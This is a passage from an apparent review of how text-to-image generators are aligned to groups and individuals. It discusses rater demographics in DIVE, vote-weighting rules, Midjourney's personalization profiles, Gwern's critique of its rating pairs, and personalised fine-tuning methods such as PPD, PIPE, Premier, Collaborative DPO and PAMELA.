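The largest difference was between Black and White raters. After controlling for age, gender and topic, the probability that a Black rater scored personal harm higher than a White rater did was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability for women compared with men was 0.55. For harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Age alone made almost no difference.

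Such gaps can still change whether an image is judged safe. Safety teams often collect only three to five ratings per image and average them. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed as safe. But each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the repeated draws largely reused the same few people's answers, and some of these images may have been counted by chance.

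### What a chosen panel can represent

The LIVS panel represents only its 18 members, who gave a great deal of time and mostly came through cooperating organisations. Even a random sample of 18 people would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Collecting 2,100 comparisons from each member records their preferences precisely, but adds little information about the rest of a city of roughly two million.

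A small panel can still be the right choice when the aim is to include knowledge most people lack. A wheelchair user can see that a path is too steep, and a large random sample might include very few wheelchair users. But this knowledge is a reason to trust the panel more on accessibility than on, say, whether a square looks inviting.

DIVE has many more raters and can support claims about average differences between groups of online participants across many disputed images. It can't show what young Black women think of a single image, because each of the 30 groups gave only about one rating per image. It measures perceived harm rather than taste, and the team did not train an image generator on the ratings.

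Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) warn in *Negotiative Alignment* that a single consensus measure can obscure the views of marginalised people. Averaging each group separately is better, but it can still hide disagreement within a group. In DIVE, overall agreement between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When Rastogi and colleagues grouped raters by one or two traits, agreement within the groups was still only 0.19 to 0.33.

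They also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, this gave 0.326/0.235, or about 1.38, the highest ratio of any group. These raters agreed with one another more than with other people, though their agreement with one another was still fairly low. For East Asian raters aged 44 or over, the ratio was 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. After correction for the number of tests, only groups of Black raters were clearly more cohesive than chance would explain.

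Demographic traits are therefore a weak guide to an individual's judgement. If a developer picks one Black and one White rater at random, the White rater will judge an image more harmful about 43% of the time, counting ties as half. A small language model also could not stand in for the groups. When the team told it to answer as a member of a group, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 with that group's ratings.

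### One tally, three winners

After choosing the raters, we still have to decide how much each should count. Suppose nine residents, three of whom use wheelchairs, vote on three designs for a public square. They vote in as many rounds as they like, and each sticks with one design throughout.

| Residents | Votes each | Design chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 who doesn't use a wheelchair | 18 | A |
| 5 who don't use wheelchairs | 2 | B |
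| 3 who use wheelchairs | 4 | C |

The winner depends on what counts equally:

| Equal weight for each | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 45% | 25% | 30% | A |
| Person | 11% | 56% | 33% | B |
| Group | 8% | 42% | 50% | C |

In the last row, each group has half the total weight, divided equally among its members. The five people who chose B therefore contribute 5/6 of one half, or 42%, to B, while the wheelchair users contribute their whole half to C.

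Giving every vote equal weight is the simplest rule but the hardest to defend, because people with more time to vote get more influence. Pick-a-Pic's heavy users partly benefited from this rule. LIVS seems to have used it too, since Mushkani and colleagues trained on all the comparisons together and report no weighting by person. Eighteen people completing all five rounds of 750 comparisons would have produced 67,500, but the raw total was 42,235, so some panellists may have had considerably more influence than others.

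Equal weight per person fixes this, but a small group will usually lose to a large one. Equal weight per group protects small groups by making each of their members count for more. Here a wheelchair user counts twice as much as anyone else, so the result depends on very few people. If one wheelchair user switched from C to B, B would win with 58%.

The result also depends on how the organisers draw the groups. If they split the other six residents by age into two groups of three, there would be three equal groups and B would win with 56%. DIVE puts South Asians and Southeast Asians in one group, which is a choice of this kind.

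In DIVE, the three rules give nearly the same result because everyone rated about 50 images and the groups are about the same size. But the design already weights the groups equally, since each ethnic group supplies about a fifth of the ratings whatever its share of the population. With these weights, the average score for personal harm is 0.96. If White raters counted for 70% and the other four groups shared the rest equally, it would be 0.84. Equal groups are useful for finding out whether groups differ, which was the purpose of DIVE, but equal weights aren't necessarily right for deciding what a generator may show.

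No weighting suits every question. If wheelchair users can't enter the square in designs A and B, it makes sense to rule those designs out and let people vote on the rest. One vote per person is probably fair for choosing the style of the benches.

Mushkani calls combining judgements "a governance choice" and thinks cities should record disagreement. In a related study, he trained a model to predict separate scores for six groups of residents, along with an overall score, so that planners could see where the groups differ. A generator asked for a single picture can't show these differences. Mushkani and colleagues therefore suggest keeping one shared generator and adding layers that adapt it to particular groups or individual users.

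## Midjourney: a personal profile on top of a shared default

Midjourney, which people use through a website and the chat service Discord, is the best-known commercial image generator that can adapt to individual users. The company launched a test version of "model personalization" in June 2024. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company explained that a prompt leaves many aspects of a picture undefined, and that its algorithms had so far filled these gaps with preferences that generally reflected the combined tastes and biases of the Midjourney community.

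Midjourney's help page *Personalization* gives the example prompt "a cat in a field of poppies". The prompt doesn't specify the medium, the light, the colours or how close the cat is, so for anyone without a profile, the model fills in these details with the community's usual choices. Before the launch, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described personalization as a change in the model's bias rather than a style, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, V7 before summer, video by end of year*. If so, it should matter most for short prompts, which leave the most unspecified.

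### Making a profile

At launch, users ranked pairs of images on the website or liked other members' images on the Explore page. After at least 200 ratings or likes, they could add `--p` to a prompt to personalize the results. Midjourney then attached a short code to the prompt, and anyone with the code could apply the same taste to their own pictures. The stylize setting controls the strength of personalization, from 0 (off) to 1,000, with a default of 100.

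At the end of 2024 the company lowered the threshold to 40 ratings. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improves with 2,000, but users should no longer need 10,000. The same update let each person keep several profiles, such as for different projects. One person can want pale watercolours for a children's book and harsh flash photography for a record sleeve, and a single profile would average those preferences, much as pooled votes average the preferences of different people.

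The update also added mood boards, which users build from images in their own files, on the web or in their Midjourney gallery. Because a mood board is a small set of demonstrations rather than the comparisons behind a ranking profile, it suits people who already know what they want and can find pictures of it. According to Midjourney's help page *Moodboards*, adding or removing images produces a new code, and old codes keep working even after the user deletes the board. Users can combine mood boards with ranking profiles. In October 2026 Midjourney was prototyping or discussing separate strength controls for each, according to community-kept notes in Prompt FAQs' *Midjourney Office Hours* (2026).

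### From V7 to V8.2

Personalization was off by default in version 6. Version 7, released in 2025, turned it on by default and required users to rate about 200 images first, according to Digital Watch's *Midjourney's V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality*.

Version 8 relied on profiles even more. Its first test version came out on March 17, 2026, according to Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). In *V8 Alpha*, Midjourney said it was still working on the model's default look and encouraged people to use personalization, even at the maximum strength of 1,000. Profiles from version 7 carried over. Midjourney later made V8.1 the default model and said personalization remained consistent with version 7.

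V8.2 followed on July 24, 2026, according to the software vendor Powerdrill. Midjourney's announcement, *Version 8.2*, which contains no measurements, promises that personalization will "understand" a user's taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, and that new profiles draw on a larger and better pool of images.

Midjourney has also changed how people make profiles on its website. Users now scroll through a list of images and click on some of them, instead of choosing between two at a time. *Personalization and Web Updates* describes the list as faster, more accurate and more fun, and says it spares users the anxiety of one-to-one comparisons, but again gives no figures to support the accuracy claim.

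Midjourney still has a shared default, and users' ratings help to form it, so people with a personal profile can also influence what everyone else gets. When Midjourney released the V8 test version, it told users that the best way to improve the model was to mark their own images as liked or disliked. It also thanked users for the ratings that made V8.2 possible.

Profiles affect what people see as well as what they make. The gallery's For You view draws mostly on the user's global profile, according to Midjourney's help centre. If likes in the gallery change that profile, the two could reinforce each other, because someone who mostly sees pictures that suit their profile has fewer chances to like anything else. The effect may be small, since *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025), from Niji Journey, the anime-style generator that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush,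 says that likes change the global profile only very slightly and don't affect a user's other profiles.

### An undisclosed method and an informal test

Midjourney has not published how a profile alters the generator or any controlled test of whether people prefer the results. Researchers have published methods that give a generator a user embedding, but there is no public evidence that Midjourney uses one. Old profiles work with new models, but this doesn't show whether Midjourney uses embeddings, since the company could have kept users' ratings and calculated new profiles from them.

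Niji Journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) describes the closest thing to a test. Participants ranked pairs of images, and the team made a personal style from each person's rankings. The team then used these styles to generate images in many categories, shuffled them and asked the participants to pick their favourites. The developer who ran the test thought many of the images were dubious, but reports that the people whose styles produced them picked them every time.

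Mixing in other people's styles helps rule out the possibility that someone who prefers their own profile to the default is just tired of the default and would have liked a stranger's profile as much. But Niji Journey doesn't report how many people took part or how many choices they made, so readers can't judge how strong the result was.

According to the same post, the team invited 10 people early in development to make about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser admitted that two people hadn't come and that he had done the ratings three times himself. Niji Journey compares a profile of that size to a fingerprint. The story suggests that long series of ratings capture something stable about a person, but this need not be taste in style, since someone who always chose the sharper picture, or the one with a cat in it, would also get the same profile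 each time.

Early users' impressions varied. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature* concluded that the feature would make little difference in most cases, especially for people who don't use Midjourney heavily.

### Gwern's 5,445 ratings

The most detailed criticism comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher. His *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* (2024) calls the feature inefficient, noisy and crude, but still recommends it. After making 5,445 ratings in about a week, he could see that his profile reduced the default "Midjourney look", with its many colours and single centred figures, but he felt that the ratings after about the first 400 added very little.

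Gwern blames the choice of pairs. Many images were malformed, many were close to pornography, and some came up repeatedly. The images seemed to be paired at random, so they differed in many ways at once. If someone prefers a De Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, their choice doesn't show whether they like abstract art, dislike swimsuits or noticed a fault in the photograph. He proposes pairing well-formed images that are as similar as possible except in their aesthetics.

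He also argued that a good preference model should be able to predict more than 95% of his choices by then, so it should ask him about the rest. The information in a vote, in bits, is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first image. An even chance gives 1 bit and a 95% chance gives 0.29, so Gwern reckons that an uncertain pair is worth more than three times as much as a predictable one.

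A vote can be hard to predict because the system has too little information about the user's taste, or because the user has no clear preference between the two images. The best pairs are ones where the user has a clear preference that the system can't yet predict. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to a user loving muted colours and loving saturated ones, and it shows a muted and a saturated version of the same landscape. A user who loves muted colours would pick the muted version 90% of the time, and one who loves saturated colours would pick it 10% of the time. The system predicts an even split, and the vote provides $1 - H(0.9)$, or 0.53 bits, of information about the user's taste. If it shows two almost identical muted landscapes instead, both kinds of user choose at random. The system again predicts an even split, but the vote provides no information about taste.

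Gwern guessed that better selection of pairs could achieve more with 50 comparisons than he was getting from over 1,500. He didn't test this, but a rough calculation shows that random pairs could waste many votes. Suppose a user values muted colours 1 point more than saturated ones on the Bradley–Terry scale. If two images differ only in colour, the user picks the muted one 73% of the time, and about 15 votes are enough to put the expected result two standard errors from an even split. If the images also differ in quality and subject, and this adds a random difference with a standard deviation of 3 points, the user picks the muted one only 61% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 74 votes. If half of the random pairs don't contrast muted with saturated colours, the total rises to about 150, ten times as many as with pairs that differ only in colour.

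Random pairs are slow in this example, but they eventually work. That fits the experience of another user who replied to Gwern. They had ranked about 2,000 images, most of which they would never have wanted to make, and found that the profile still captured some of their main tastes.

Gwern's estimate that the benefit faded after 400 ratings is weaker evidence than his criticism of the pairs. He was one person judging an early version by eye, and Midjourney later said that 2,000 ratings still help, also without publishing data. Gwern mentions fatigue as another possible reason for the poor returns, since after a lot of rating he had to force himself not to take the easy option and choose the glossy, unoriginal picture. Tired raters who choose such pictures would push their profiles back towards the pooled taste they were trying to get away from.

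Some of Midjourney's later changes, particularly the lower threshold and the better pool of images, address Gwern's complaints. By 2025, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, he was recommending personalization as a way to make illustrations that don't look like generic AI output.

### Rating pictures that someone else asked for

People who rank images for a Midjourney profile mostly judge results from other people's prompts, whereas Pick-a-Pic's voters wrote their own prompts and wanted the pictures. Gwern ignored the prompts because the images often failed to follow them. Ignoring them keeps prompt following out of the profile, but people can still choose an image for several other reasons that have little to do with their lasting taste.

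Quality is the easiest of these to separate from personal taste. If nearly everyone rejects a picture with a deformed hand, one user's rejection of it isn't evidence of that user's particular taste. A system with many people's votes can estimate what the average person would choose and learn from the choices where the user differs. Midjourney has enough votes to do this, but it hasn't said whether it does.

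Subject matter is harder to handle because Niji Journey gives conflicting advice about it. It tells users to skip pairs if they like neither picture, and says that 200 ratings of pictures they really like are worth more than 1,000 of pictures they don't. But it also asks them to judge each picture within its category, even if the category doesn't interest them, because a person who rates only pictures of women will get a profile that produces poor pictures of men. Someone who dislikes food photography can follow the first piece of advice and skip every picture of food, but their profile will then have little data to use when they need a picture for a menu.

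Niji Journey's developers noticed the effect when they studied other people's profiles. The profiles that produced especially handsome men all belonged to women, whose occupations and artistic ability varied widely. The developers also thought they could identify cat lovers from how their profiles rendered "a cat in pajamas". They concluded that people stylise what they care about. A simpler explanation is that these users often chose pictures of attractive men or cats, and the profile learned the subject along with the style. To separate taste in subject from taste in style, the system could easily generate the same man or cat in two styles and show users both.

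Mood and purpose also affect which picture a user picks. A person may pick the brighter picture on a dull afternoon, or a plain one while working on a presentation. Separate profiles help with purpose if the user keeps them apart. To account for mood, the system would have to repeat some pairs on different days, although Gwern found repeated images a waste of his time.

The scrolling list collects judgements faster but doesn't remove this confusion. A user who clicks on a photograph of a cat in soft light could still be choosing it for the cat or for the light. The list also adds an ambiguity that pairs don't have, because a user who doesn't click on an image may have disliked it or scrolled past without noticing it. As with thumbs-up ratings, the system also has to allow for how readily each user clicks.

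Midjourney could test its profiles by setting aside some of each user's choices between two pictures of the same subject, then checking whether the profile predicts those choices better than the shared default does. Maerten and colleagues have published accuracy figures for predicting individuals' ratings, but Midjourney has released nothing comparable.

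## PPD: training one generator to serve many users

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), unlike Midjourney, explain how they fit one generator to many people, in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*. Later papers often compare against their method, PPD. Training a separate generator for each person would be impractical with thousands of users, and each generator might not learn from what different users' votes have in common. PPD instead trains a single generator on everybody's votes, with information about who cast each one. After training, the generator takes a user's profile along with the prompt.

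### From four comparisons to a user embedding

PPD represents people by examples of what they chose. Pick-a-Pic records little about its voters beyond an anonymous ID. The simplest approach, giving the generator this ID as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the user's position, would leave new users without a position in the list. Dang and colleagues also decided against relying on surveys, because people's descriptions of their preferences often don't match their choices.

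For each user, PPD takes four past comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the preferred image and the rejected one. It asks LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, to describe every image, explain how the images in each pair differ in style and quality, and summarize the differences in a user profile. One profile mentions soft-focus backgrounds and warm lighting. The user embedding is the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at the profile's last token (a word or part of a word), rather than the text itself. The model writes the profile with some randomness, so the same four comparisons can produce slightly different embeddings.

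To check that the embeddings differ between people, the team trained a classifier to tell which of 300 users an embedding came from. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. The embeddings therefore contain information that distinguishes users, but it may not be about their taste. The vision-language model also receives the prompts, so someone who keeps generating cars is easy to recognise by subject. Another published profile lists wood grain, unusual front grilles and large windows, which seem to describe what the user's pictures showed more than how they looked.

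### Feeding the embedding to the generator

PPD builds on Stable Cascade, an open generator in which one part turns the prompt into a heavily compressed image and two others decompress it. PPD changes only the first part, where cross-attention layers connect the image with the prompt. In these layers, each region of the unfinished image produces a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the tokens whose keys match best.

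PPD places a second layer beside each of these, with keys and values that come from the user embedding $u$, and adds the two results:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(uW'_k)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)uW'_v$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. The matrices $W'_k$ and $W'_v$ are new. Training adjusts only the added layers, which have about 150 million parameters in total. It sometimes replaces $u$ with zeros so that the generator also works for someone without a profile.

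If the embedding enters as a single vector, the second softmax covers only one item, so its output is always 1. The layer then makes the same adjustment to every region of the picture, which suits a general preference for warm light better than a preference that depends on the object.

### A loss with one extra input

PPD's loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with one addition. To make the difference visible, let $\Delta$ be the trained network's error on an image minus the reference model's error on the same image:

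$$\Delta(x,y,u) = \|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y,u,t)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,y,t)\|^2$$

With $\kappa$ for the scale factor $\beta T\omega$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta(x^w,y)-\Delta(x^l,y)]\big)$$

$$L_{\text{PPD}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta(x^w,y,\mathbf{u})-\Delta(x^l,y,\mathbf{u})]\big)$$

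The reference model never receives $u$, so everyone's version of the generator departs from the same starting point.

Suppose one user prefers the muted version of a landscape and another prefers the saturated version. Diffusion-DPO has to give both users the same implied probability of preferring the muted version. The average loss is lowest when that probability is 50%, but it is still 0.693. PPD can give each user's choice a probability of 98%, which reduces the average loss to about 0.02. One generator could then make muted pictures for the first user and saturated ones for the second.

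However, the loss doesn't force the network to use the embedding $u$. If both users prefer a well-formed hand to a deformed one, the network can reduce the loss for both by drawing better hands and ignoring $u$. Training on real votes therefore produces some mixture of general improvement and personal adjustment, and the loss doesn't measure the two separately.

### Synthetic users

Dang and colleagues first tested PPD on three artificial users, each defined by an existing score so that their tastes were known exactly: CLIP, the LAION aesthetics predictor or HPS v2. The team relabelled Pick-a-Pic's image pairs according to each score and used a list of three numbers as each user's embedding, such as (1, 0, 0) for CLIP. After training, they generated images for the prompts in PartiPrompts once for each user and measured them with that user's score.

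| Training of Stable Cascade | CLIP | LAION aesthetics | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's votes | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with user embedding | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Separate Diffusion-DPO model for each score | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD's images scored higher than the untuned generator's on 61% of prompts by CLIP, 90% by the aesthetics predictor and 93% by HPS v2. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative, because that model also used the relabelled data and the embedding. PPD's images scored higher in 58%, 81% and 79% of those comparisons. The Diffusion-DPO model in the second row was at a disadvantage because it was trained on the original votes, not on labels derived from the three scores.

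The last row shows what PPD gives up by serving all three users with one model. It achieved 70% of the separate models' gain on CLIP, 54% on aesthetics and 77% on HPS v2. That is a good result for a single set of layers, but a real service would have far more than three users. These users also agree about a lot, since training on ordinary pooled votes raised all three scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well PPD would serve people who want opposite things.

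The team then gave the trained model mixed embeddings, such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), although it had been trained only on the three pure ones. In the published examples, mainly for a prompt about a labradoodle in a black beret teaching calculus, each score generally rose or fell with its weight. The prompt and the generator stay the same, so the examples also show that the embedding itself changes the picture. Someone could use the weights as sliders to trade prompt following against visual appeal without retraining the model.

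### Real users and an automated judge

To test PPD on real people, the team used the actual votes in Pick-a-Pic. They dropped 824 users who had made fewer than four comparisons, trained on most of the rest, and held some users out of training. The test covered 277 users whose votes were in the training data and 192 held-out users. Each user's embedding came from four of their comparisons, and PPD and the untuned Stable Cascade each made an image from one further prompt by that user.

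Dang and colleagues report an average win rate of 76% in the abstract, but 83% for seen users, 78% for unseen users and 81% overall in the results section. They don't explain the discrepancy. With samples of this size, the gap between seen and unseen users could easily be chance. PPD therefore seems to do about as well for unseen users, without further training, as for people whose votes helped train it. This is its main practical advantage over methods that learn a fixed embedding for every user.

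A multimodal model from OpenAI judged the images instead of people. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* identifies it as GPT-4o in the main text and GPT-4o mini in the supplement. The model received the user's four comparisons and predicted which of the new images that user would prefer. The team asked twice, reversing the order of the images the second time, and discarded inconsistent answers. On pairs from Pick-a-Pic where the user's real choice was known, this procedure was right 83% of the time.

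That is respectable accuracy, but there is no figure for the same judge without the four comparisons, so it's unclear how much the judge relied on the individual's taste. The judge also used the same kind of evidence as PPD's embedding. If four comparisons give a misleading picture of someone, the generator and the judge can make the same mistake, and the judge will still prefer the generator's image.

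The team also tried adding the written profile to the prompt. The resulting images reflected some of the user's preferences but often departed from what the prompt asked for. In the published examples, PPD followed the prompt more closely, which supports using an embedding instead of a longer description.

### Users as mixtures of other users

Four comparisons are very little information about a person, and several later methods supplement them with what is known about other people. In 2026, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, in *PIPE*, dropped the vision-language model, which they consider expensive and too sensitive to wording. They treat each user's reward as a weighted sum of the rewards of $K$ base user types:

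$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y)$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $\lambda_{u,k}$ that best fit the user's recorded choices. Suppose there are two base types, and image A scores 1 point higher than image B for the first type but 2 points lower for the second. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2, A leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$, so the user has a 60% chance of choosing it. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the chance is 25%. The weights form the user embedding, which enters the generator through added cross-attention layers like PPD's, and training again uses Diffusion-DPO.

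A few weights are easier to estimate from limited data than a long list of unrelated numbers, but no set of weights can describe someone whose taste the base types don't cover.

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes individuals instead of types. It uses FLUX.1 Dev and 1,000 training users, each with 40 to 80 liked images. Each user's embedding is a 30 by 1,024 grid of numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings and the new layers together so that the generator gets better at reconstructing the images each user liked. It does not use rejected images, so Premier learns from examples of what users like rather than from comparisons.

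The embedding then acts on each token of the prompt separately. FLUX has a modulation vector $m$, which scales and shifts signals inside the network and is normally the same for every token. Premier adds a personal direction to it:

$$m_i^{\,j} = m + \Delta_{\text{shared}}(e_u,p_i) + \Delta^{j}_{\text{distinct}}(e_u,p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th token, $e_u$ is the user embedding and $j$ indexes the network's blocks. The same profile can therefore affect the cat and the flowers differently in a prompt for a cat among poppies.

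For a new user, Premier keeps the trained embeddings fixed and looks for the combination that best fits the user's images. With fewer than eight images, this worked better than training a new embedding from scratch. With a longer history, training a new embedding scored better, though the difference was hard to see. Reducing the number of training users from 1,000 to 100 lowered the average preference score from 0.70 to 0.50, probably because there were fewer tastes to combine.

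Wang and colleagues also tested fitting the generator separately to each person, which Dang and colleagues had dismissed as impractical. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA matched users' preferences slightly better than Premier but followed prompts less well, for example drawing two aeroplanes when the prompt specified three. LoRA needed 10.7 MB of storage and 1.2 hours of training per user, compared with 61 KB and 30 minutes for Premier. Premier's shared layers take up another 1.8 GB, so it uses less storage than LoRA only when there are more than about 170 users.

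### Borrowing from neighbours

Collaborative DPO uses similarity between people more directly. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph that links users to the attributes they like or dislike, such as a colour palette or texture. A small network turns each user's place in the graph into an embedding, and can also embed a new user from their likes and dislikes. The similarity $w_{uv}$ of two users depends on how many attributes they share.

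The training loss for a comparison by user $u$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(u) + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_v w_{uv}}\sum_{v} w_{uv}\,L_{\text{DPO}}(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the user's nearest neighbours. The second term treats the comparison as if each neighbour had made it too, but with less weight. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.15, so the neighbours together count for 15% as much as the user.

The method tunes a language model that writes editing instructions, such as turning a sofa hot pink. FLUX, which is not tuned, then carries them out. Dunlop and colleagues give the example of someone who always adds a stone fireplace and a worn leather sofa to pictures of rooms. Similar users also like exposed ceiling beams, so the system adds beams that this person has never asked for. A home decorator might welcome the suggestion, but it changes the picture's content as well as its style. The team acknowledges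 that such tailoring could narrow the range of styles people see.

### Stable traits and past prompts

Midjourney's users can keep separate profiles for different projects. *PrefGen* (2025) instead represents each user with two embeddings, one for stable traits and one for preferences that depend on context.

*Draw Your Mind* (Kim, Ahn and Seo, 2025) proposes DrUM, a method that represents a user by their past prompts, with ratings where available. DrUM selects a representative tenth of these prompts and blends their encodings with that of the new prompt. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mixture. When $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new prompt has 70% of the weight and the selected past prompts share the other 30%, with higher-rated prompts counting for more.

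DrUM changes only the text conditioning, the numerical form of the prompt that the generator receives. Kim and colleagues trained its adapter to reproduce the text encoder's output, using 3.3 million captions and no images or preference votes. The approach works with several versions of Stable Diffusion and with FLUX, without retraining them.

This is convenient, but a person's prompts show what they asked for, not which results they liked. Someone may have typed "castle at sunset" fifty times because no image came out right. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely DrUM's images matched both the new prompt and the old ones, so an image could score well by including subjects from earlier requests.

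### Better images or a better fit?

The table lists the main comparisons for the methods with reported win rates. The ViPer model is an automatic judge that scores an image given examples of what a user likes and dislikes.

| Method | Opponent | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD, unseen users | Untuned Stable Cascade | GPT-4o | 78% |
| PIPE | Untuned SDXL | – | 66.2% |
| PIPE | PPD | – | 63.2% |
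| Premier | Untuned FLUX.1 Dev | ViPer model | 87.6% |
| Premier without separation of users | Untuned FLUX.1 Dev | ViPer model | 61.8% |
| Collaborative DPO | Pooled DPO and DPO with private embeddings | 50 people | 61.6% of three-way choices |

PPD's 78% win rate over untuned Stable Cascade, a lead of 1.27 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, could come from better pictures for everyone, a better fit to the user, or both. If the whole lead came from general improvement, PPD would have done just as well with any stranger's profile. If it all came from personal fit, PPD without a profile would have done no better than untuned Stable Cascade.

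General improvement may well account for much of PPD's lead. Diffusion-DPO ignores who cast each vote and still won about two-thirds of its comparisons with untuned SDXL. For the real-user version of PPD, the team also used PickScore, which measures pooled taste, to choose the penalty strength, $\beta$. They trained a Diffusion-DPO model at the same setting and show some of its images, but they report win rates for real users only against the untuned generator.

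Premier provides the clearest evidence that this matters. Wang and colleagues noticed that ordinary training taught their model only generic preferences, and that different users got similar images. They added a dispersion loss, which penalises the model when different users' embeddings change the modulation vector in similar ways. Without this loss, images varied much less between users, yet the model still beat untuned FLUX 61.8% of the time. A generator can therefore win most comparisons with little personalisation. The full method won 87.6% of the time, which suggests that separating users did help it match their individual preferences.

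Wang and colleagues also showed 40 experts six images a user had liked, then asked them to choose between Premier's image and another method's. The experts generally preferred Premier's. But they were guessing what someone else would like, and the other methods used the examples differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the right profile either.

PIPE's win over PPD is more informative than its win over SDXL, because PIPE and PPD both use preference training and user embeddings. But if the Bradley–Terry rule held across PIPE's two results, PPD would beat untuned SDXL only 53% of the time, a much smaller lead than Dang and colleagues found for PPD over Stable Cascade. The judges, users and base generators may all differ, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, or apply a win rate from one of these papers to another.

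Dunlop and colleagues partly separated fit from attractiveness by asking 50 participants two questions. Participants read a description of a synthetic user's likes and dislikes, then compared edits from three models. When asked which edit the user would prefer, they chose Collaborative DPO 61.6% of the time, pooled DPO 21.0%, and a PPD-like version with a private embedding for each user 17.4%. When asked which edit was more visually appealing, they still chose Collaborative DPO most often, but only 46.5% of the time. Its edits were therefore more attractive in general, and its larger lead on the first question suggests that they also fit the user better. The private embeddings did no better than pooled training on the first question, although they had done better on an automatic measure.

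None of these results comes from comparing an image made with the user's own profile against one made with a stranger's. Such a test would use the same generator, prompt and starting noise for both images, and the user would choose without knowing which was which. General improvements would affect both images, so a judge choosing on quality alone would pick the user's own profile about half the time. If 100 users made one choice each, 60% picking their own profile would be two standard errors above chance. PPD's interpolation examples come close, since only the embedding changes, but their "users" are automatic scores rather than people. Niji Journey mixed other people's styles into an informal test but reported no numbers.

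The choice of stranger also matters, because users may recognise their own favourite subjects in the result. When Wang and colleagues used images from games such as *Genshin Impact* and *Arknights* as a user's examples, the generated characters closely resembled those in the examples. Pairing users who asked for similar subjects but chose different styles would be a harder test and a better measure of taste.

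*PIPBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for generating images from a short prompt and a few images the user has liked. Replacing those liked images with a stranger's would be easy.

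## PAMELA: predicting one person's ratings and steering by them

Maerten and colleagues asked people to compare images made for their own taste with images made for someone else's, a test that PPD's evaluation didn't include. They made the images using PAMELA, which combines a dataset of individual ratings with a reward model that predicts how much a particular person will like a picture. A language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, leaving the generator unchanged, and the reward model selects the version whose image it predicts that person will like best.

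### Why each picture needs many raters

The dataset has 5,077 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, two recent generators. Of these, 1,977 imitate artworks and 3,100 imitate photographs of subjects such as buildings, food and products. The prompts vary style and subject separately, so a liking for watercolours can be told apart from a liking for landscapes. About 200 people rated an average of 365 images each, one at a time, by moving a slider between "bad" and "excellent". They gave about 70,000 ratings, and roughly 15 people rated each image.

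It helps to think of a rating as a sum of four parts:

$$r_{ui} = q_i + g_u + t_{ui} + e_{ui}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of image $i$ that raters agree on, $g_u$ is how generously user $u$ rates in general, $t_{ui}$ is the user's personal taste for this image, and $e_{ui}$ is error from passing causes such as a bad mood. With only one rating, we can't tell whether an image is good or just happened to suit its rater. Averaging several people's ratings gives an estimate of $q_i$. If the personal parts typically vary by 1 point, a single rating is off from $q_i$ by about 1 point, and the average of 15 is off by about 0.26.

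Suppose an image averages 3.0 on a five-point scale, and someone who usually rates half a point above everyone else gives it a 5. Their expected rating was 3.5, so the remaining 1.5 points reflect taste and error. No one rated the image twice, so only the person's other ratings can help separate taste from error. That requires many ratings from each person as well as many for each image.

Few earlier datasets have many ratings per image and also record who gave them. Pick-a-Pic has about two votes per image. PIP, a collection of 300,000 ratings of generated images by 3,115 users, has one rating per image. LAPIS (artworks) and PARA (photographs) have about 25 ratings per image and record who gave them, but they contain no generated images.

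### How the predictor works

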